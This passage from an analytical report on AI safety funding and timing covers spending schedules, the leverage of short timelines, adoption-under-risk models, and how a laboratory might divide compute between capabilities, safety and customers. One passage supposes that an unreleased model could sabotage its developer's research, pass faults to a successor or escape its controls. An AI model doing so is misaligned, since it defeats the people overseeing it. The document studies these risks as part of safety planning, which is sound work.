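The precise rates deserve little trust. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who guessed their values, reports spending "at least five minutes" on each and sometimes no more. More than half of the wealth behind the funding estimate belonged to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies went bankrupt less than a month after the model was published. When a later version drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best schedule with a single change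 in 2030 was about 8% before then and 6% after. A funder who doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how hard safety will be should therefore spend far more slowly than one who is sure that AGI is near and safety is hard.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety* uses an older toy model in which the funder also spends faster when AGI is closer, but at much lower rates. Spending peaks at 3% a year if the median forecast for AGI is around 2050, and at 5% if it is only a decade away. The rates are probably lower largely because the toy model's funder can use leftover money for other good things afterwards, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about making AGI go well. An earlier draft of the toy model gave leftover money no value, and its best spending rates were much higher, sometimes reaching 100% of the budget. A forecast can therefore justify very rapid spending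 on safety mainly when the money has no other good use.

Cook and Corlouer also considered a fire alarm, a moment shortly before AGI when the funder learns exactly when it will arrive. Their main results assume no alarm. With a six-month alarm in which the funder can spend 10% of the remaining money, the chance of success rises by 36% in relative terms. Under the best schedule, a funder who expects the alarm spends more beforehand rather than saving up for it. One likely reason is that they assume last-minute research goes better when there is more earlier research to build on. They also assume that doubling the budget in an emergency produces only about 4% more research. Waiting for a reliable forecast before funding research could therefore reduce the chance of success, even if the forecast eventually comes.

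Gan (2026) reaches a related conclusion about computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finding that safety research funded at customers' expense should usually come early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger that follows.

The spending model can also estimate the value of the forecast itself. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a funder who was nearly certain of a 2039 median with one who had correctly switched to a 2027 median and adjusted spending to match. The switch raised the funder's chance of success by about 40% in relative terms, and a correct switch in the other direction raised it by about 20%. But the gain was close to zero when the funder's confidence in one of the two timelines changed by less than ten percentage points, and even a move from 40%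 to 60% made little difference. Most new forecasts change people's confidence by similarly small amounts. On Cook's figures, a funder who is already uncertain shouldn't rewrite the budget for each new forecast.

### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

People who urge preparation for early AI often say that such work has more leverage, meaning that it achieves more if AI does arrive early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this claim separately from the question of how likely each scenario is. It considers worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It accepts that the earliest world is the most neglected and has a higher risk of AI taking over. But it argues that later worlds give people more time to build up money, staff and understanding, and that preventing a takeover is worth more if humanity then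 makes good use of its survival.

To estimate this last factor, each researcher multiplied several probabilities, including the chance that a tiny group doesn't seize power and the chance that the people in charge have good enough values. One put the chance of a very good future, given no AI takeover, at 21% for the 2027 world and 27% for the 2035 world. The other put it at 4.4% and 6.8%. By the first researcher's estimates, a person achieves more by preparing for 2027 only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that world than in the 2035 one. By the second's, the threshold is 54%. Both also rated 2045 worse than 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Both say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

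The thresholds are more useful than the guesses behind them because we can use the 1/r rule to estimate when a person is likely to pass them. Suppose that safety researchers do one unit of work a year from January 2026. If they start from nothing, they will have done two units by the end of 2027 and ten by the end of 2035, so an extra unit is worth five times as much in the 2027 scenario, which easily passes both thresholds. If they have already done 20 relevant units, the totals are 22 and 30, so an extra unit is worth only 36% more in the 2027 scenario, which passes one threshold but not the other. The case for concentrating on very short timelines therefore depends heavily on how much existing research still applies.

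Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start immediately should probably prepare for short timelines, while funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations need staff and new researchers need training. The movement that supplies much of the philanthropic money for AI safety has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow to between two and six times their 2027 level by 2035. Slower progress might also give funders a long period to pay for AI researchers they trust.

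These estimates leave out one advantage of work for an early scenario. If AI takes longer than expected, the people who prepared for 2027 can usually apply their skills to other problems, whereas a project that won't produce useful results until 2040 can't help if AI arrives in 2028.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

In this dispute, Ord argues that most people shouldn't bet on either short or long timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, he gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving between three and 100 years from now. He defines it as AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Even people famous for expecting AI soon have wide distributions. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task is 2028, but he gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by then and a 10% chance of arriving after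 2050.

Ord now thinks that another book about existential risk could still matter, though he used to think it would come too late. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives only a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. By the same reasoning, many other slow projects are still worth doing, such as a PhD, a new organisation or a new field of research. Ord guesses that if somebody's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for when transformative AI might arrive.

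The result depends on the forecast used. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, so by his forecast a five-year book begun in March 2026 would keep less than half of its value. The calculation covers only the risk of finishing too late. Ord accepts that direct safety work has an extra advantage now because so few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of lateness. Someone choosing between a book and a year of technical research should consider both factors.

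Ord thinks that governments and academics do too little to prepare for early AI, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little that pays off after five years or more. In his interview with Wiblin, he recommended that individuals specialise in different periods so that the field as a whole covers the full range. This is good advice for a field, but a small laboratory can't staff every scenario. It would do better to check what everyone else is doing, then choose the dates for which its own people are unusually well placed.

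### The comparison most of these models leave out

Most of these models compare safety work aimed at one date with safety work aimed at another, or safety spending now with safety spending later. Only Gan also weighs safety research against capabilities research, as rival uses of the same computing power. Cotton-Barratt deliberately avoided that comparison because he had no good way to weigh a reduction in existential risk against more ordinary benefits, which here would include a better medical model or a cheaper programming assistant. If fast deployment makes an extra year of safety research twice as valuable, a laboratory has a strong reason to speed up the safety projects it has already decided to fund. Whether it should move people from capabilities to safety depends on what fast deployment does to the value of their current work, which the 1/r formula does not include.

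Cotton-Barratt's models and the spending models also assume that safety spending can't change when AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge this limitation, but it matters more when the new safety researchers come from capabilities teams, because their departure may delay the next system. If the field does 1,000 researcher-years of safety work a year, a one-month delay adds about 83 researcher-years before the deadline. It also makes customers wait a month longer for the system's benefits.

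## What models of adoption under risk recommend

Governments and developers can choose deployment speed as well as predict it, by delaying a release, restricting who may use a system or taxing its use. Several economists and a philosopher have worked out how fast society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful, and their answers affect what safety research is worth.

How a decision-maker should respond to a forecast depends on whether they can control the speed of adoption. A laboratory that can't affect the date has to pick safety projects that will finish in time. Someone who can delay a system for a year can also benefit from safety projects that take a year longer, but loses a year of the system's benefits. For them, fast adoption is a reason to delay as well as to do safety research, and when little is lost by delaying, there is less need to move researchers quickly. The forecast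 also has to describe what will happen if nobody intervenes, because a regulator can't decide whether to regulate using a forecast that already assumes new regulation.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology's productivity grows faster, but it may have harmful uses that come to light in a "disaster" at an unknown date. Every sector using it then suffers damage, and some can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so society grows more confident by waiting. The best path in the model is therefore to adopt the technology gradually,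 starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest.

Let N and O be a sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses, which is the old technology's output plus yearly damage of δ times the sector's new output. Old and new output grow at rates g_O and g_N, and society discounts the future at rate ρ. Dividing by ρ − g converts a growing yearly amount into its value today.

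In the economists' numerical example, the discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows at 2% a year and the initial chance of harm is 20%. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. Applying the rule to a sector where damage is twice output, after 30 years without a disaster, gives these results (the old technology's output in that year is 100):

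| Growth of the new technology | Extra output from switching | Expected loss from switching | Best year to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 20 | 18 | 29 |
| 3.8% a year | 72 | 120 | 38 |

Faster growth makes the gain 3.6 times as large and the expected loss 6.7 times as large. A stuck sector's damage would grow forever at almost society's discount rate, so even damage in the distant future adds heavily to the loss. Waiting also gives up relatively little, since most of the technology's value lies far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption across the whole economy, with damage ranging from one to five times output, should take about 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth.

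This paradoxical result depends on growth staying close to the discount rate forever. With a discount rate of 6% and everything else unchanged, the sector in the table should switch in year 20 if the technology grows slowly and in year 13 if it grows quickly. If growth exceeds the discount rate, as it might if AI transforms the economy, the model gives no answer. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth favours faster adoption when the damage is smaller than the output, because even a stuck sector is eventually better off.

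The economists also find that private companies adopt the technology too early at either growth rate, because they bear only part of the damage they cause. They suggest taxes that differ by sector, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Safety research can make adoption worthwhile sooner. If research halved the chance of getting stuck, the sector in the table could switch to the fast-growing technology in year 28 instead of year 38. The research might be unglamorous work, such as making sure a hospital can still run without its AI system. It would also protect companies that had switched too early.

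### Learning about harm from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harm equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that harm can be discovered only through use. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

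An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 90% as much as the first, and a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting real harm. The last two columns give the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period.

| How society learns | Chance that AI is harmful | If adoption is reversible | If it is irreversible |
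|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| It doesn't | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| From use | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| From use | 27% | 100% | 45% |
| In the laboratory | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | 27% | 0% | 0% |

At a 27% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.08 on average in the first period. But it reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, and there is a 73% chance of then enjoying the benefit safely, which is worth 0.66. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is therefore well worth the expected first-period loss. If it is irreversible, adopting in just under half of the economy balances the value of learning against the risk of being unable to abandon harmful AI. The ability to learn from use can also slow adoption. At a 20% chance of harm, a planner who couldn't learn anything would adopt everywhere, while one who can learn from irreversible use would hold back in some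 of the economy.

The main disagreement between the two sides is whether harms can be discovered without widespread use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume they can. They call this a simplification, but defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread. Gans replies that laboratory tests work better for drugs and building materials than for anything that depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everybody uses it. ChatGPT's launch gives each side some support, because OpenAI knew about most of the chatbot's weaknesses beforehand but not how much they would matter.

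Gans assumes that learning rises in proportion to use, which is generous to fast adoption. If a fault harms one user in 100,000, releasing a system to ten million people should produce about 100 cases, which is plenty to reveal the fault. Releasing it to a billion would mainly harm more people. Gans's assumption is closer to the truth for harms that appear only when almost everyone uses a system, because a limited release reveals much less about them.

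Better testing is especially valuable in this model. With a 27% chance of harm, full reversible adoption is worth 0.58 in total. A perfect laboratory test during the first period, with no adoption until it is finished, would be worth 0.66, because nobody would be harmed during the test. Gans finds that research that limits damage partly replaces early adoption when people learn from reversible use, since discovering a harm sooner matters less if the harm is smaller. When people learn in the laboratory and can't reverse adoption, such research makes early adoption more attractive.

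### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in its model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology, through development or deployment, and can't reverse the scaling. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is at least as willing as society to take risks, either because others bear some of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

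The regulator should impose what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit. She works out the path she would choose if she ran the company herself with only her own information, forbids the company to go beyond it, and revises this cap as evidence arrives. The company may go slower. Since it is more willing to gamble than society, it will hold back only for reasons that would also persuade society to hold back. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule offers a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows and however much it likes to gamble. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

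The proof doesn't show where the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question to democratic debate, along with who should enforce the cap and how. But they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because scaling up has since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

They add that a slower pace gives safety researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe, and assume that this is no easier, and may be harder, once the technology is in wide use. If so, a year of safety research is worth more before mass deployment than after it. Who sees the results also matters, because a company that privately discovers a danger can slow down, but one that finds its system is safe can't speed up unless the regulator, whose knowledge determines the cap, learns this too. Publishing safety research, or at least showing it to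 regulators, therefore has benefits that a company would miss if it counted only its own.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, launching now would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

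Waiting is usually an option, though, and safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's simplest formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the logarithm comes out negative, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays in years:

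| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

When safety improves very slowly, people die of other causes faster than the risk falls, so waiting is pointless. When it improves very fast, only a short wait is needed. Long delays are best only when safety improves at a moderate rate. Safety research and delay are therefore more valuable together than separately. At a starting risk of 50%, raising the pace of safety progress from 1% to 10% a year changes the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting more than nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%.

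At that point the formula recommends launching, despite an almost one in five chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept this risk for humanity as a whole. The formula accepts it largely because Bostrom leaves out everyone who might be born later, along with what he calls arcane considerations, including the moral status of digital minds. He acknowledges that very long delays can be best in theory if future generations count and the delay makes their existence more likely. His result fairly answers the question he poses, but a government that also cares about people not yet born needs a different calculation.

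A more detailed version of the model separates the time until AGI exists from any deliberate pause before full deployment. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. Safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, and slower after that. For many settings, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years. In some cases, speeding up development is worthwhile because it brings the windfall sooner.

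The windfall is plausible, but its size is an assumption. If it is real, a laboratory should be ready to move much of its capabilities staff to safety on the day it has such a system, and it needs enough safety specialists beforehand to direct them. The most useful forecast would then be how long the laboratory will be able to wait before releasing the system, since a wait of only two weeks would waste most of the windfall.

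Bostrom is cautious about turning any of this into policy. He warns that a pause that comes too early could discredit later ones, an exemption for national security could shift control of AI to the military, and a temporary ban could become permanent. A leading developer could pause alone until a competitor caught up, but he notes that any current lead is only a few months.

Another problem is that in Bostrom's main models, the catastrophe happens at launch. During the pause, the developer would be running the most powerful system in existence and asking it to help with safety research. Bostrom considers a rise in background dangers at this stage, such as new bioweapons and war, but these models leave out the chance that the system itself causes a disaster before its release.

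### Danger over time and danger at each step

Whether speed is dangerous depends partly on when the danger arises. *State risk* builds up as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition, for example while many people can use AI to design a pathogen and few can defend against it. *Step risk*, which economists often call transition risk, comes from each advance to a stronger system, such as switching on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict.

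In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show that faster progress can make humanity safer from state risk, which builds up over the time spent at each level of technology. They multiply the hazard at each level by the time spent there and add up the results. If the total is X, the chance of survival is e^(−X). At a hazard of 0.1% a month, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving a dangerous period of 200 months, and a 90% chance if it passes through the same levels of technology in 100 months. Stopping partway would eventually make catastrophe certain, because even a small hazard adds up without limit if it persists.

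Step risk, by contrast, does not depend on speed in the simplest case. Ten advances that each carry a 2% risk leave an 82% chance of survival whether they take ten years or one. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) allow for other cases by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on each advance, so it multiplies the total step risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, which could happen if experiments are more dangerous when they are run at the same time.

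Faster progress can therefore make some safety research less valuable. Halving the hazard during the 200-month period raises the chance of survival by almost nine percentage points, but halving it during the 100-month period adds less than five, because the shorter period carries less total risk. Halving the risk of each of the ten steps adds almost nine points at either speed, though researchers have less time to achieve this when progress is fast.

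Trammell and Aschenbrenner's (2025) optimism depends on safety keeping up with technology. They give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of other technological progress. Speeding up the dangerous technology can then make catastrophe certain when survival had been possible. They think the opposite is more typical, since richer societies are willing to sacrifice more consumption for safety, and they conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". But safety research with a lot of what Ord calls serial depth, where each step has to wait for the last, looks like the counterexample.

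Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result applies to an acceleration of all technology together. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. Deploying AI faster while its safeguards develop at the old pace is a different kind of acceleration, so the newsletter 2PM goes too far when it draws a much simpler lesson from the work: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun" (*Strategy*, 2026). An objection in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* points to another option, spending a larger share of resources on safety while keeping growth the same. This would lower the hazard at each level of technology without requiring an answer to whether going faster is safer.

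### Which harms depend on adoption

A forecast of public adoption is most useful for harms that grow with the number of users and how heavily they rely on a system. Dependence is the clearest example. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools use large language models, it may be impossible to withdraw them, even if they turn out to harm learning. Suppose a system is replaced after three years. If a billion people adopt it at once, they accumulate three billion years of use. If the number of users instead climbs steadily from zero to a billion over that period, the total is half that. Faster adoption therefore increases exposure and gives schools less time to notice a problem, which is a good reason to study the effects early and keep it possible to withdraw the system.

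Ordinary misuse, such as fraud, also grows roughly in line with the number of users, but most of the risk of catastrophic misuse is present long before most users have adopted the technology, because one success may be enough. If every ten million users include one person with a 10% chance per year of causing a disaster, the yearly risk is 10% with ten million users, 65% with 100 million, and almost 100% with a billion. Safeguards against this kind of misuse therefore need to be ready at release, and a forecast that adoption will take five years instead of two is a poor reason to postpone them.

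Some harms don't require public adoption, including those Bengio fears from AI designing AI. An unreleased model could sabotage its developer's research, pass its faults on to its successor or escape its controls. Adoption surveys are little help in estimating these risks. More relevant evidence would include how much of the developer's research the model does, what it can access and how closely people check its work.

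Slow release can make these dangers worse. A company that keeps a powerful model to itself for a year before releasing it is exposed during that year to whatever the model might do inside the company. A forecast of slow release is therefore a reason to assign more safety researchers to the risks of internal use, and to start that work before the model exists.

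## How to divide compute between capabilities, safety and customers

In two papers from autumn 2026, Gan works out how a laboratory should divide its chips between developing stronger models, doing safety research and serving customers. The papers account for what the laboratory and its customers lose when chips move to safety research, so they reflect the choice a laboratory faces more closely than most models of timing do.

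### A laboratory with three uses for its chips

Both papers follow one laboratory from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals by the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

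Total computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. At full speed, the laboratory spends 50% of it on capabilities research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is total compute and x is the share that goes to capabilities research. The factor φ(F) measures how much a model of capability F speeds up research. It grows tenfold over the period, because better models help to build their successors. The square root represents diminishing returns, so halving the share for capabilities research slows progress by 29% at any given moment. Because compute keeps growing, a laboratory that halved this share from the start would finish only 4.1 months late.

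Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

where time is in months and s is the share of compute for safety research. Half of the learning at the usual 5% share needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory learns something simply by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns. Tripling the safety share from 5% to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 37%.

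The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where h is state risk and k is step risk. Both rise with capability, and safety knowledge lowers both in the same proportion. A month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of the hazard at every later date, including the hazard from models that don't exist yet. Most of the danger comes late. Capability doesn't pass its halfway mark until month 15, and three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

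### Who should give up the compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but who can't delay any level of capability by more than a year and must limit how much customers lose. In the main results, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

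If all the extra compute for safety research comes from customers and the shares stay constant, safety research can have 14.8% of compute throughout, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Varying the safety share over time lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers. The laboratory starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces that share in stages, returning to 5% when capability reaches the halfway mark. Customers lose less by giving up a given share early on, when models are weak and compute is scarce. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, this schedule reduces it to 14%.

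Moving a percentage point of compute from capabilities research to safety delays the end of the period by about three days, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before stronger models arrive. It therefore reduces the total hazard 25% more than moving a point from customers does. But customers must wait longer for better models and for the compute that capabilities research will free up when development ends. Capabilities research is the better source only if these delays harm customers at most 25% more than losing a point of their own compute would.

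Taking compute from capabilities research delays the end of development, and how much customers lose from the delay depends on how much of the freed compute they can use. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95% when development ends, so they lose 68% more if safety takes a percentage point of compute from capabilities research than if it takes the point from them directly. If they can never use more than their original 45%, they lose 6% less. Taking safety compute directly from customers is better for them only if they can use more than 63.5% of all compute after development ends.

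The choice of source makes little difference when customers sacrifice little, but it becomes important when they sacrifice more. The table shows the lowest chance of catastrophe that Gan found for three sizes of sacrifice, when the shares can change over time.

| Services customers give up | Capabilities research keeps 50% | It may be cut, and customers can use all the freed compute | It may be cut, and customers can use none of it |
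|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Customers who have lost most of their compute place a very high value on what remains. Once the sacrifice exceeds about 30%, taking further safety compute from capabilities research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that capabilities research frees. A society that believed it faced a 51% chance of catastrophe would surely give up more than two months of AI services, so the lower rows may be a better guide than the main result.

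### What the threshold suggests about adoption

Gan doesn't model how people and organisations adopt AI, so applying the 63.5% threshold to adoption forecasts is an interpretation. If customers can immediately use the compute freed when development ends, they are adopting AI quickly, and delaying capabilities loses a lot of value. If they can't, some chips will sit idle, and delay loses little.

On this reading, a forecast of fast adoption is a reason to protect capabilities research and take compute for safety from today's customers. This is compatible with the 1/r rule, under which fast deployment can make safety research more valuable, because that rule is about how much safety research is worth doing, which adoption barely affects in Gan's model. For a small sacrifice and constant shares, the best safety share is 14.8% if customers can use all the freed compute and 14.3% if they can use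 none. The best share for capabilities research changes much more, from 50% to 41%.

A forecast that adoption will take years also needs to specify whether the wait begins when the final model arrives, because that determines whether slow adoption makes delaying the model more or less harmful. Suppose customers need six to 24 months after the final model arrives to make full use of the compute, perhaps because they can't retrain staff for a system they haven't seen. Delay then does more harm than if they could use everything immediately, because it postpones the whole expansion, and each later month of service is worth more as compute grows. If customers' capacity instead grows whether or not the model is ready, as they replace old databases and regulators write rules, finishing early gains them less. Even so, at the small sacrifice, capabilities research becomes the better place to take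 compute from only if customers would need more than 53 months from the start to use all the compute, which is about three years after full-speed development ends.

The forecast also has to be about demand for compute, and AI companies' revenue is probably a better guide to that than user numbers or surveys of workers.

The model leaves out a large part of the case for worrying about fast adoption. Its hazard depends on how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve, but not on how many people use them, so fast adoption counts only as a benefit. If the hazard also included dependence on AI or everyday misuse, serving fewer customers would itself reduce it, which would strengthen the case for moving compute from customers to safety research.

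A forecast of how long development will take hardly changes who should give up compute, because the threshold stays at about 61% whether the period at full speed lasts nine months or 36. But safety research achieves much more when development takes longer. If development took 36 months with the same 75% risk at full speed, the plan that lowers the risk to 51% in the main case would lower it to 25%, because knowledge would have twice as long to build up.

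### Promising a limit on danger

A regulator might want to promise the public a result, such as a maximum level of risk, instead of a share of compute. The AI Futures Project suggests both kinds of rule. It was responding to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development deliberately. The group describes four options:

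- The government orders a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.
- Companies must use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities research.
- Companies may use AI for their own AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it at, for example, 1% a month.

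Under the second option, companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would then have to share it with competitors. The group thinks a cap on risk would be best if competent assessors existed, partly because fixed shares slow development mostly while capabilities are low, when extra time is least useful.

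*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to limit delay to 12 months. The cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would create a monthly hazard 57 times that total, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute in safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits, because even 30 months is too short.

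The paper also describes a policy, called learn-then-replay, that comes close to this limit. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and develops no stronger model. Waiting is fairly safe at this stage because the first model poses little danger. By the end of the year, compute has quadrupled, so 12.5% of it is as much as 50% was at the start. The laboratory can then follow its original development path a year late while using the other 87.5% for safety research.

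Learn-then-replay satisfies both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and at the assumed productivity it is 2%. But customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13% of the value of five years' services, because compute grows so fast that most of the value comes near the end. Few AI companies would survive such a gap in sales without public money.

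If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, a much milder version is enough. The laboratory learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its compute to capabilities research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. Customers lose 4.1% of five-year services, and the chance of catastrophe is again 8%. Under the plan that leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe, they lose less than 0.4%. Both results assume equally productive safety research, so much of the gap between 51% and 8% reflects how much customers and developers give up.

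Because nobody knows how productive safety research will be, a regulator who fixes the shares of compute can know when development will finish but not how dangerous it will be. If she caps the hazard instead, the length of the delay becomes uncertain. In the simulations, a cap that delays development by a year at the assumed productivity delays it by 25 months if productivity is half as high and by 52 months if it is a quarter as high. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that stretched development from 18 to 30 months would actually raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model.

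Choosing the split requires much less knowledge than promising what it will achieve. Gan tested a regulator who must fix the shares before learning how safety research works. Across ten versions of the technology, with productivity from a quarter to one and a half times the assumed level, her choice was within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant shares for someone who knew. The shortfall was larger when she did not know whether safety research also speeds up capabilities, reaching 5.9 points for a small sacrifice when customers could use all the freed compute. Uncertainty about productivity is therefore a poor reason to delay changing the split, though it does make it unwise to promise a particular result.

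### Why a richer society might choose more safety

Gan recommends moving compute towards safety early and away from it later. Two well-known economic models of growth imply the opposite order. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) describes a society in which some technologies save lives and others threaten them. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while an extra year to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. Under standard assumptions, the value of life can rise faster than consumption, and society then prefers to give up some growth for safety. In a 2013 summary for the NBER Reporter, Jones explains that this also shifts research towards life-saving technologies, because the returns to inventing them rise.

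Aschenbrenner applied this idea to human extinction in 2019 and 2020, in early versions of the paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Scientists in his model work either on consumption or on safety. Total consumption raises the hazard and total safety spending lowers it. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, is

u × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

where c is consumption per person, u is a constant for the value of being alive, and γ measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption. For example, let γ be 2 and u be 5. When c is 1, a year of life is worth four years' consumption. When c doubles to 2, it is worth nine. People will therefore give up a larger share of their income for the same reduction in risk.

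If safety spending lowers risk at least as strongly as consumption raises it, and γ is high enough, the share of scientists working on consumption falls towards zero. If γ is lower and safety spending reduces risk more strongly, the share working on safety shrinks instead, because growth already lowers the risk. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing this.

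In Gan's model, by contrast, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls by at least 10% a month, as long as neither share has reached a limit. One reason is that the regulator gives customers' services the same weight at every date, however well off customers become. Another is that the danger ends with the 18 months, so what the laboratory learns late has little time to reduce it. A third is that learning depends on safety research's share of compute, not the amount. The laboratory learns no more per month from 5% of a much larger stock of chips than it did from 5% at the start, but customers could do far more with those chips.

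Gan's model is more relevant to a laboratory planning the next two years, because Jones's effect works through incomes, which take time to rise. Fast adoption could raise incomes sooner by bringing forward the economic gains from AI, which would be a reason to expect public support for safety spending to grow. But a society that waited until it was rich to pay for safety could be too late if Gan's 18 months came first.

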